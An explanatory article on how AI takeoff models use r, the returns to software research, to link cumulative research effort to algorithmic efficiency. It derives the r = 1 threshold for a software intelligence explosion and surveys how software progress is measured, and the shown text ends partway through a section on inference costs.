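# How takeoff models relate cumulative research effort to AI software progress: the parameter r and how its value is set

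## What r measures and why forecasts of AI progress need it

The returns to software research, written r, is the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Economists worked out the same quantity for computer chips, crop yields and whole economies before anyone applied it to AI. Forecasters now use it to model AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. Takeoff models contain a feedback loop, because AI may come to do the research that improves AI. In the simplest of these models, r alone determines whether that loop makes progress speed up or die away.

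### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and partly because researchers find better ways to use the compute they have. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, so its new abilities came almost entirely from compute. Software covers nearly everything else: the design of the neural network, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools developers add to a finished model.

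Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures software quality. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a developer needed 100 units of compute last year to train a model to a certain test score, and better methods cut that to 33 units this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. They cite an estimate of the same threefold yearly gain for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A tripling is about 1.6 doublings, or one doubling every seven and a half months. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which averages roughly 2.5-fold a year.

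Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With this year's methods, 100 units of physical compute do what 300 units did last year, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If the developer also buys three times as many chips, effective compute rises ninefold. The measure lets a forecaster put all AI systems on one scale, whether their quality comes from more chips or better ideas. Using it requires assuming that every software improvement is worth some definite amount of extra compute, which is a strong assumption. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a helpful conversation and giving it a simple interface, and Forethought points out that it is hard to say how much progress that represents.

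### Research input and the meaning of r

Research input, R, is the effort that goes into improving AI software in a given period. Modellers can measure it in researchers, inflation-adjusted money, compute, or some mixture of these. Cumulative research input is its total up to a given date. This total matters because today's software incorporates what researchers found in every earlier year as well as this one.

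If the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of their cumulative input takes longer than the last. A field that has used 1,000 researcher-years and employs 100 researchers will take ten years to double its cumulative input, and another twenty to double it again. For the total to double at regular intervals, the workforce has to keep growing.

If cumulative research doubles, the compute needed to train the 100-unit model falls by an amount that depends on r. If r is 1, algorithmic efficiency doubles once and the model needs 50 units. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice and the model needs 25. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, and the model needs 71 units; cumulative research would have to quadruple to bring that down to 50. Researchers estimate r by reversing this calculation. When the compute needed falls from 100 units to 33 in a year,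 r is about 1.6 if cumulative research doubled over that year, and 1 if it tripled.

In economic terms, r is an elasticity, meaning that a one per cent increase in cumulative research raises efficiency by r per cent. This definition applies while research input grows at a steady rate, because a sudden surge of researchers, many of whom duplicate each other's work, adds proportionally less. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for a related quantity that also has its threshold at 1 but otherwise takes different values. With no duplication of work, an r of 2 in the sense used here is 1.5 in his.

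### Origins in the economics of growth

The idea comes from attempts to explain why economies grow. Many models of the early 1990s treated growth as the product of research and implied that a country with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted this, because their research workforces had grown much larger without a corresponding rise in growth rates. In his modified model, long-run growth depends on population growth, which determines how fast the supply of researchers can expand. Ord describes the two effects that slow progress in Jones's equation as "stepping on toes", when people working at the same time get in each other's way, and "fishing out", when the easy ideas are found first and only harder ones remain.

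Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this fishing-out effect across a range of industries, products and firms. They found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

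The value of r can be high even where ideas get harder to find, as the chip figures show. Over four decades, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled every two years, or around twenty times in the same period. Each new doubling of density took more research than the last, yet a doubling of research still produced several doublings of density. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and colleagues' value of r for the American economy as a whole is only about 0.32. Because r varies so much between fields, nobody can infer its value for AI software from research in general.

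### Davidson's takeoff model

Much of the interest in r for AI goes back to Tom Davidson's work at the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His median answer was about three years, with a range from under one year to more than twelve. He guessed that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, then simulated how quickly the largest training run would grow by that factor. Effective compute in his simulation is the product of software quality, the computing power a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. An earlier forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, called Bio Anchors, had software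 improve along a fixed exponential trend. Davidson expected research budgets to rise as AI grew more valuable, and AI to do more and more of the research, but a fixed trend cannot reflect either change. His model therefore has software and hardware improve in response to research spending, as he explained in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. This requires a rule for turning cumulative research into better software, which r provides.

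### Why the value 1 matters once AI does the research

When people do the research, companies decide how many researchers to hire. As long as the workforce grows at a steady rate, software improves at a steady rate, faster if r is high and slower if it is low, and r = 1 has no special significance. This changes when AI systems do the research, because the size of the workforce then depends on the quality of the software it is improving. For example, if running an AI researcher takes half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many.

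Forethought illustrates the result with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips can at first run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write the next 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the 3 papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

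The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is r = 1, where each doubling requires exactly twice as much research as the last. The research required then grows as fast as the workforce, so each doubling takes the same time. Forethought's slowing case has an r of about 0.6, and the accelerating case has an r of about 1.7. The table below gives the same calculation for three round values of r, assuming that chips stay fixed, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work, and that the first doubling takes six months.

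| r | Research needed for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before | Length of the first three doublings when AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 6, 12 and 24 months |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2 and 3 months |

In the accelerating case, called a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps speeding up through better software alone. Taken literally, the model implies infinite efficiency after a finite time, which is eight months in Forethought's example. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality before then. Software must eventually reach physical limits, and r would fall below 1 before it did.

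Progress can still be very fast when r is below 1. The threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and progress that is slowing can still be very fast if it starts fast enough. Forethought works through a case with r at 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After these five doublings, which take about 300 days in total, the software is about 30 times better.

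The threshold also rests on the assumption that research consists only of thinking. Epoch AI cautions that experiments probably drive a good part of the progress, and that better software may not greatly reduce the compute they need. If so, the simple model overstates the case for an explosion, because a growing workforce of AI researchers would share a fixed supply of compute for testing their ideas.

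Automating AI research was fairly hypothetical a few years ago. It is less so now, judging by the company figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

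### The choices behind a value of r

The value of r for AI software depends on what counts as output. The threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues cite covers pretraining only. For the whole process of making a model, they list one estimate of 3.5-fold and another of tenfold. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold is 1.6, so this choice alone can double r. The value also depends on whether one measures the compute for training a model or for running it. As Chan and colleagues note, the compute for running a model translates most directly into a number of AI researchers, yet the existing estimates of r for AI research use training compute.

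The measure of input matters as much as the measure of progress, since r is in effect a ratio of two growth rates. Headcounts at AI companies include people who do no research. Spending has to be adjusted for price changes, and no existing index suits a business in which compute gets rapidly cheaper and salaries do not. The modeller then needs a method for estimating r from the two series. Computer chess has frequent records of both effort and improvement, according to Epoch AI, but in most areas of software the best data give only an average rate of progress over several years, and a statistical estimate from a single average will be imprecise.

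Estimates of r describe a past in which people did the research and compute grew every year. Applying them to AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips requires corrections in opposite directions. A shortage of compute for experiments lowers r. Counting improvements in what AI can do, as well as reductions in the compute needed to run it, may raise r, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the returns to efficiency and to capability separately and finds that an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

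The corrected value then goes into a forecasting model. The modeller must also decide how quickly r declines as software approaches its limits, and how much the tasks that AI still cannot do hold back the rest. The modeller then has to check the result against what happens inside AI companies. This is difficult from outside, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

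## The equations that link cumulative research to software progress

The parameter r combines the effects of duplicated work among people researching at the same time and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A single number is enough while research input grows steadily, but two fields with the same r can behave quite differently once research input jumps or stops growing. The equation behind r, which Jones introduced to describe whole economies, represents the two effects separately.

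### The law of motion

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods for measuring returns to research. With R standing for research input, the equation they start from is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. On the right, R is the research input at that moment, and θ is a constant that converts research into a rate of progress. θ affects how fast software improves but not whether progress speeds up or slows down.

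The exponent λ is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research input. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, doubling the workforce overnight multiplies the pace by 2 to the power 0.7, or about 1.62, because some of the new researchers repeat what others are already doing.

The exponent β measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find. When efficiency doubles and the workforce stays the same, the rate of proportional improvement falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0.5, the rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

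If β is zero, improvements never get harder, and a constant workforce produces constant exponential growth. Erdil and colleagues note that Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is this case with λ equal to 1, and that it belongs to the family of models Jones criticised. If β were negative, each improvement would make the next one easier, and a fixed team of human researchers would make faster and faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, along with historical studies of software, firmly indicate that improvements get harder. The rest of the derivation therefore assumes that β is positive.

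The equation suits some measures of progress better than others. Erdil and colleagues recommend it when exponential growth in research input should eventually produce exponential growth in A, and they use this condition to test definitions of A. For example, if a chess program's rating rises by a steady number of points a year while research input grows exponentially, the rating itself is the wrong choice for A. A measure that multiplies by a constant factor with each fixed gain in rating would fit.

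### From a growth rate to a running total

Cumulative research does not appear in the law of motion, which only relates today's progress to today's research. It enters when one integrates the equation. Multiplying both sides by A to the power β gives

$$A^{\beta-1}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is now the rate of change of A to the power β, divided by β. Adding up both sides from time 0 to time t gives

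$$A(t)^{\beta} = A(0)^{\beta} + \beta\theta\int_0^t R(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

So A to the power β is the sum, over past periods, of each period's research input raised to the power λ.

This running total differs from a plain count of researcher-years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the plain count, which treats 200 people working for one year as equal to 100 people working for two. In the running total, with λ at 0.7, the larger team's year counts as 1.62 years of the smaller team's work rather than 2. The two counts agree if λ is 1. Both also lead to a simple relationship when research input grows at a constant rate, which is the case r describes.

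### Why r is a ratio of two growth rates

Suppose research input has grown at a constant rate, g_R, for a long time. The plain count of past research then grows at g_R too. R to the power λ grows at λ times g_R, and so does its running total. Since A to the power β keeps pace with that total, A itself must grow at λ/β times g_R. Writing g_A for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency,

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

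Each doubling of cumulative research therefore produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.56, r is 1.25.

Davidson's 2023 forecast used the same relationship in the other direction, to predict software progress from growth in investment. *Takeoff speeds report*, the detailed write-up of his model, measures algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020, in units of "2020-FLOP per FLOP", where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Davidson guessed that real investment in AI software would grow by about 25% a year once governments and companies recognised what AI was worth. Using an r of 1.25, he calculated that software would improve by about 31% a year.

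Cunningham and colleagues reach the ratio by a different route, which also shows when it fails. Taking logarithms of the law of motion and differentiating gives, in the present symbols,

$$\frac{d\log g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

If research input and efficiency both grow at constant rates (balanced growth, in economics), the left-hand side is zero and the equation reduces to g_A/g_R = λ/β. At other times, the ratio of the two growth rates does not equal r. Because algorithmic progress has historically been smooth, they treat the ratio as a fair approximation of r for the past, but they do not expect the approximation to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development.

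The approximation can be poor even before that happens. If research input in a field with λ = 0.7 and r = 1.25 has long doubled every two years and then starts doubling every year, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually doubles too, but only gradually. Two years after the change, efficiency is growing only 0.91 times as fast as research input. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input at that point would therefore put r below 1. If the growth of research input slowed instead, the ratio would overstate r for a while.

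### When research input stops growing

Now take a field whose workforce has been constant from the start. Cumulative research grows in proportion to time, and so does the running total. When cumulative research doubles, A to the power β doubles, and efficiency rises by a factor of

$$2^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.56, this is 1.79 doublings, compared with 1.25 under steady growth in input. The figure is higher because the extra researcher-years come from more time rather than from more people working in parallel, so duplication does not get worse.

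Historical growth rates determine the ratio of λ to β but not their individual values. An r of 1.25 is compatible with λ = 1 and β = 0.8, or with λ = 0.35 and β = 0.28. If the workforce is constant, a doubling of cumulative research yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency in the first case and 3.6 in the second. A forecaster who takes r from a period of rapid hiring and applies it to a period without hiring therefore also needs a value for λ.

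A real research workforce is more likely to grow for years and then level off, in which case it shifts gradually from one rule to the other. With the values used so far (λ = 0.7, β = 0.56), the first doubling of cumulative research after the workforce levels off brings 1.37 doublings of efficiency, and the second brings 1.55. The gain from each later doubling approaches 1.79 as research from the growth years becomes a small part of the total.

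A sudden increase in research input has the opposite effect, and here λ matters more than r. If AI raised research input a hundredfold overnight, the pace of progress would rise 25-fold with λ at 0.7 but only fivefold with λ at 0.35. These figures assume that the increase comes entirely from more researchers. Davidson and Houlden treat faster thinking differently, because one researcher working 30 times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. In their calculation, replacing each human with 30 AI copies speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and making every copy think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5. Both figures include a reduction because experimental compute stays fixed.

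### The threshold when AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all the research and that physical compute is fixed. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input is proportional to efficiency. Writing R = cA, where c is a constant, and substituting it into the law of motion gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

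Doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2 to the power λ. It also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2 to the power β. As software improves, the growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, these cases correspond to r above 1, equal to 1, and below 1.

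This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a fixed human workforce, which requires β to be negative. The conditions differ because, in the software model, better software supplies more researchers. Davidson and Houlden point out that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the stricter condition in their work on AI and growth.

Whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the assumption that research input rises in exact proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two elasticities that would have to be measured. The first is how strongly AI capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency, and the second is how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities. In their version, progress accelerates if r multiplied by both elasticities exceeds 1. Setting R proportional to A assumes that the two elasticities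 multiply to 1. If a 10% gain in efficiency raised effective research input by only about 5%, r would have to exceed 2 before progress sped up.

### How long each doubling takes

The same equation gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before. At every point in the second doubling, A is twice what it was at the corresponding point in the first, so the growth rate is 2 to the power (λ − β) times as high. The second doubling therefore takes 2 to the power (β − λ) times as long. Because β equals λ/r, this factor is

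$$2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$$

Davidson and Houlden use this formula to step their simulation from one doubling of software to the next.

r determines whether doublings get longer or shorter, and λ determines how quickly they do so. With λ at 0.7, each doubling takes 1.13 times as long as the last if r is 0.8, 0.91 times as long if r is 1.25, and 0.78 times as long if r is 2. The following table applies these factors when the first doubling takes six months.

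| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before (λ = 0.7) | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 110 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.25 | 0.91 | 40 months | 65 months |
| 2 | 0.78 | 25 months | 28 months |

The last column is finite when r is above 1 because the lengths then form a shrinking geometric series. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the one before, the total is

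$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q}$$

With r at 2, q is 0.78, and all the doublings together take about 4.6 times as long as the first. The simple model therefore fits an unlimited number of doublings into 28 months, which makes efficiency infinite. When r is 1 or less, q is at least 1, so the doublings never get shorter and the total time grows without limit.

Software progress changes gradually as r crosses the threshold of 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.25 cuts the time for a thousandfold gain from about nine years to a little over three. Values of r slightly below and slightly above 1 give almost the same path for the first several doublings and diverge only later.

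A lower λ, with r unchanged, brings every path closer to steady exponential growth. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, which ignores duplication (λ = 1), each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and five doublings take about 300 days. With λ at 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last and the five take about 240 days. Duplication also weakens acceleration when r is above 1. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last if λ is 1, and 91% if λ is 0.7. Davidson and Houlden use a lower exponent of 0.3, which makes each doubling take 96% as long as the last at the same r. They set λ at 0.6 and halve it because, in their model, cognitive work accounts for only half of software progress and experimental compute is fixed.

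They also say they know of no good evidence on the value of λ. This gap is serious because λ determines both the size of the initial jump when AI takes over research and how sharply progress accelerates afterwards.

### Whether λ can stay constant

A constant λ below 1 allows for duplication but does not limit how fast progress can go. With λ at 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers raise the pace about 126-fold, and a million times as many raise it about 16,000-fold. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the lack of a limit is implausible. His example is a project to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, install and test each improvement, often several times over.

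AI research has similar sequential steps. A training run consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without making any single run much shorter. A million AI researchers also need enough different, useful things to do and some way of learning from each other's results. Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, the effective research input is whichever is scarcer, raw research input or parallelization technology.

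The effect on the threshold depends on how quickly that technology improves. If it keeps up with research input, an r above 1 leads to an explosion, as usual. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an r above 1 still leads to an explosion, but a later one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in all these cases, but not always sufficient.

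Past data provide little evidence of where such a ceiling lies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in coordinating them, so nobody has had reason to test how many researchers a field can absorb. He also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. That might raise the ceiling considerably all at once. He suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed period. Because every group would start from the same software, differences in their results would reflect λ and not β.

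### How the 2023 model builds research input

The equations so far treat research input as a single number. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model has to calculate that number, because people and AI share the research for most of the period it covers. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three core production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs to the software research function are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term.

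All three are CES functions, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". The simplest such function for software research would be

$$R = \left(aK^{\rho} + bL^{\rho} + cC^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where K is capital, L is labour, C is effective compute, and a, b and c are weights. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is 1, a loss of labour can be made good with compute at a fixed rate of exchange. When ρ is far below zero, the scarcest input largely determines the total, and adding more of the others achieves little.

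The level of automation determines how much of the work AI can do. As AI takes over some tasks, human workers move to the ones that remain. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example for the whole economy in which AI takes over 20% of cognitive tasks. The same workforce then covers the other 80%, so each remaining task gets 25% more labour. AI can therefore raise output well before it can do every task, although the tasks that only humans can do still limit the total.

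At each step of the simulation, the outputs of the three functions determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next step, while labour and general productivity follow paths fixed in advance. Better software raises effective compute, which raises research input, which improves software further. R = cA is the limiting case of this process, where AI does every research task and no other input is scarce.

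The CES production function combines research inputs within one period, and the law of motion turns a series of such periods into a level of software. The forum post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* stresses that evidence about one does not settle the other. Extra AI labour might speed up research only slightly within a given month because experimental compute is fixed. But that month's improvements could still make the same compute more productive in later months, and whether they do so fast enough to sustain acceleration depends on the dynamics across periods.

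Davidson accounts for duplication with a parameter called the "parallelization penalty", which serves as λ and has a best-guess value of 0.7. A lower value means a heavier penalty, which makes the name confusing. A hundredfold increase in research input speeds up progress 25-fold at a value of 0.7, but by only about 60% at 0.1.

The model's dates depend on this parameter. With the 2023 best-guess settings, it reached full automation in 2040. The forum discussion *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering the parameter from 0.7 to 0.1 added two years under the more aggressive settings, which otherwise gave 2027, and had its largest effect under the conservative ones. A value of 0.1 is extreme, but the delay is modest. In this model, rising investment and more chips also drive progress, and neither depends on software researchers working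 well in parallel.

### Notation in the main sources

Published work uses different symbols for the same quantities. Cunningham and colleagues write the law of motion for Ȧ, the absolute improvement in A per unit of time, rather than for A's growth rate, so their elasticity of Ȧ to A is 1 − β. An elasticity of 0.4 corresponds to β = 0.6, which means that better software helps researchers make larger absolute gains, but proportional gains still get harder.

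| Quantity | Symbol | Erdil and colleagues | Davidson and Houlden | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of software | A | A | S | A |
| Research input in a period | R | I | R, built from labour L and compute C | R |
| Response of the pace to research input | λ | λ | λ | ε(Ȧ, R) |
| How fast improvements get harder to find | β | β | β | 1 − ε(Ȧ, A) |
| Returns to software research | r = λ/β | λ/β | λα/β | ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |

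The α in Davidson and Houlden's version is the share of software progress that comes from cognitive work as opposed to experimental compute. They set it at 0.5, which makes their r half as large as λ/β. Their median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β give an r of 1.2 with α and 2.4 without it. S also covers more than A does, because Davidson and Houlden count gains in ability as well as savings in compute. Comparing published values of r therefore requires checking whether each one includes α and what it counts as software progress.

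### The case for this form of equation

The law of motion is an assumption, and a different equation could link research to progress. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 report, defend the idea that each doubling of cumulative research brings a fixed number of doublings of software. Their theoretical argument has three parts. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so steady progress needs a growing amount of work. A typical idea improves software by some proportion, such as halving the compute needed, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. These two rates need not be equal, so one doubling of research may correspond to several doublings of software or to less than one. They add that if a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, progress should in theory depend on the logarithm of the work done.

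The empirical evidence for these equations comes mostly from outside AI. In industries such as aircraft manufacture and shipbuilding, the cost of each unit falls by a roughly constant proportion every time cumulative production doubles. For transistors and solar panels, the pattern has held for decades. These "experience curves" relate cost to units produced, not to research, and economists often attribute them to workers learning on the job. Transistors and solar panels are closer to software, because research spending on them also grew exponentially. Across the economy as a whole, research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially, with income growing more slowly. In AI, the efficiency of image recognition and language models has risen roughly exponentially, as have the number of researchers and their funding.

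Eth and Davidson describe most of this as speculative or indirect, and they accept that a mistake in the formula could overturn their conclusions. They still consider the formula much more plausible than the main alternatives.

The evidence is also weak because nearly all of it comes from periods when research and output both grew exponentially. When two series grow exponentially, one doubles a constant number of times for each doubling of the other, even if neither affects the other. Software that improved by a fixed proportion every year regardless of how many people worked on it would produce the same pattern. This possibility (λ = 0 and β = 0) is difficult to exclude. Erdil and colleagues argue that any measure of research input should at least fit the data better than a model with λ = 0 before anyone uses it for predictions, and they find that the available measures often fail this test.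 A sharp change in research input, followed by a change in the pace of progress, would be much stronger evidence than another decade of steady growth in both.

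## Choosing a measure of software progress

The numerator of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Modellers have to infer this rate because a new AI model's performance usually reflects both more compute and better methods. Most central estimates of the yearly gain from better methods are between threefold and tenfold.

### Software progress as a residual

Estimates of software progress rest on a subtraction. A modeller first works out how performance rises with training compute when methods stay the same. A comparison of models from different years then gives the growth in effective compute. Growth in physical compute explains part of this, and the modeller counts the rest as software progress:

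$$g_A = g_{\text{effective compute}} - g_{\text{physical compute}}$$

Suppose last year's methods would need 15 times last year's compute to match this year's best model. If its developer used five times last year's compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

Software's contribution is easiest to isolate when compute is held constant. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used the same compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The whole improvement therefore counts as software. Anson Ho, who surveyed this research for Epoch AI in 2026, reports that the comparison implies a software gain of two- to fivefold a year.

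Matched pairs are rare, so most estimates use a dataset of many models, with the training compute, performance and release date of each. One approach is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute fell. This needs few assumptions, but each level has only a handful of such models, so one unusual pair can distort the estimate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, a model of similar ability that had used about five times as much training compute. Treating that pair as a trend would imply that compute efficiency grows fivefold every month, or 244-million-fold a year.

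The alternative is to fit one equation relating performance, compute and date to the whole dataset. This uses every model, but the estimate will be wrong if the equation is. In one of his own papers, Ho assumed that software quality depends only on the date, though some developers clearly have better methods than others at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

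A residual includes everything that raises performance apart from compute, and much of that may not be algorithms in the ordinary sense. Ho's survey suggests that most of the gain might come from better training data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text written by other AI models for the tasks they want the new model to do well. Ho doubts that changes in model design and training algorithms could explain the measured gains on their own. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. He is not sure that better data explains the rest, and thinks methods that save more compute in larger training runs also play an important role. To the extent that these methods explain the gains,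 the apparent progress comes from scaling up and would stop if training runs stopped growing.

Part of the gain from data is an accounting effect. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. Datasets usually record only the small model's training compute, so this appears as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, even though DistilBERT could not have been trained without first training BERT. A rise in effective compute should mean that a developer can reach a new level of ability without enlarging its largest training run, but distillation only reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level.

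Benchmarks can also inflate the residual, because developers sometimes tune models to them in ways that do little to improve performance on real work. Ho thinks the resulting error is modest.

Counting better data as software progress also affects the denominator of r. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data. If that spending has grown faster than the number of researchers, a modeller who counts better data as progress but measures input by headcount alone will overestimate r.

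### Training compute at a fixed level of performance

The oldest measurements come from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used learning curves, which show how performance rises over a training run, to measure how much compute a network needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. That amount fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a 44-fold gain, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months (95% interval of four to 25 months), a 2.5-fold gain per year.

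The standard reference for language models has been *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports its finding that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold yearly gain, which later work usually rounds to three. Ho's survey keeps the central estimate but gives a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, after a recalculation with newer data.

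This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before developers began to put much of their effort into the later stages of training, known as post-training. These stages include reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming and rewarded for success.

The usual measure of pretraining is loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. Data that Anthropic published in December 2026 indicate that loss can miss much of the improvement between models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarises the data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. If performance were defined by loss, software would appear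 to have barely improved between these models.

Loss still has advantages as a measure of pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should adopt it as a common measure, and he published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This rate can't be used directly in the numerator of r, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when methods improve. Separating the two effects requires knowing each model's training compute.

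### The cost of running a model

Training efficiency is only an indirect guide to how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, because a method that halves the compute needed to train a model may not change the compute needed to run it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated running efficiency from prices. They multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model used on a benchmark by the price per token to get the cost of the whole test. This cost includes the long written reasoning of recent models, which can make a model expensive to use even if its tokens are cheap.

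They then fitted the equation

$$\log P = b_0 + b_1\,\mathrm{logit}(S) + b_2\,t$$

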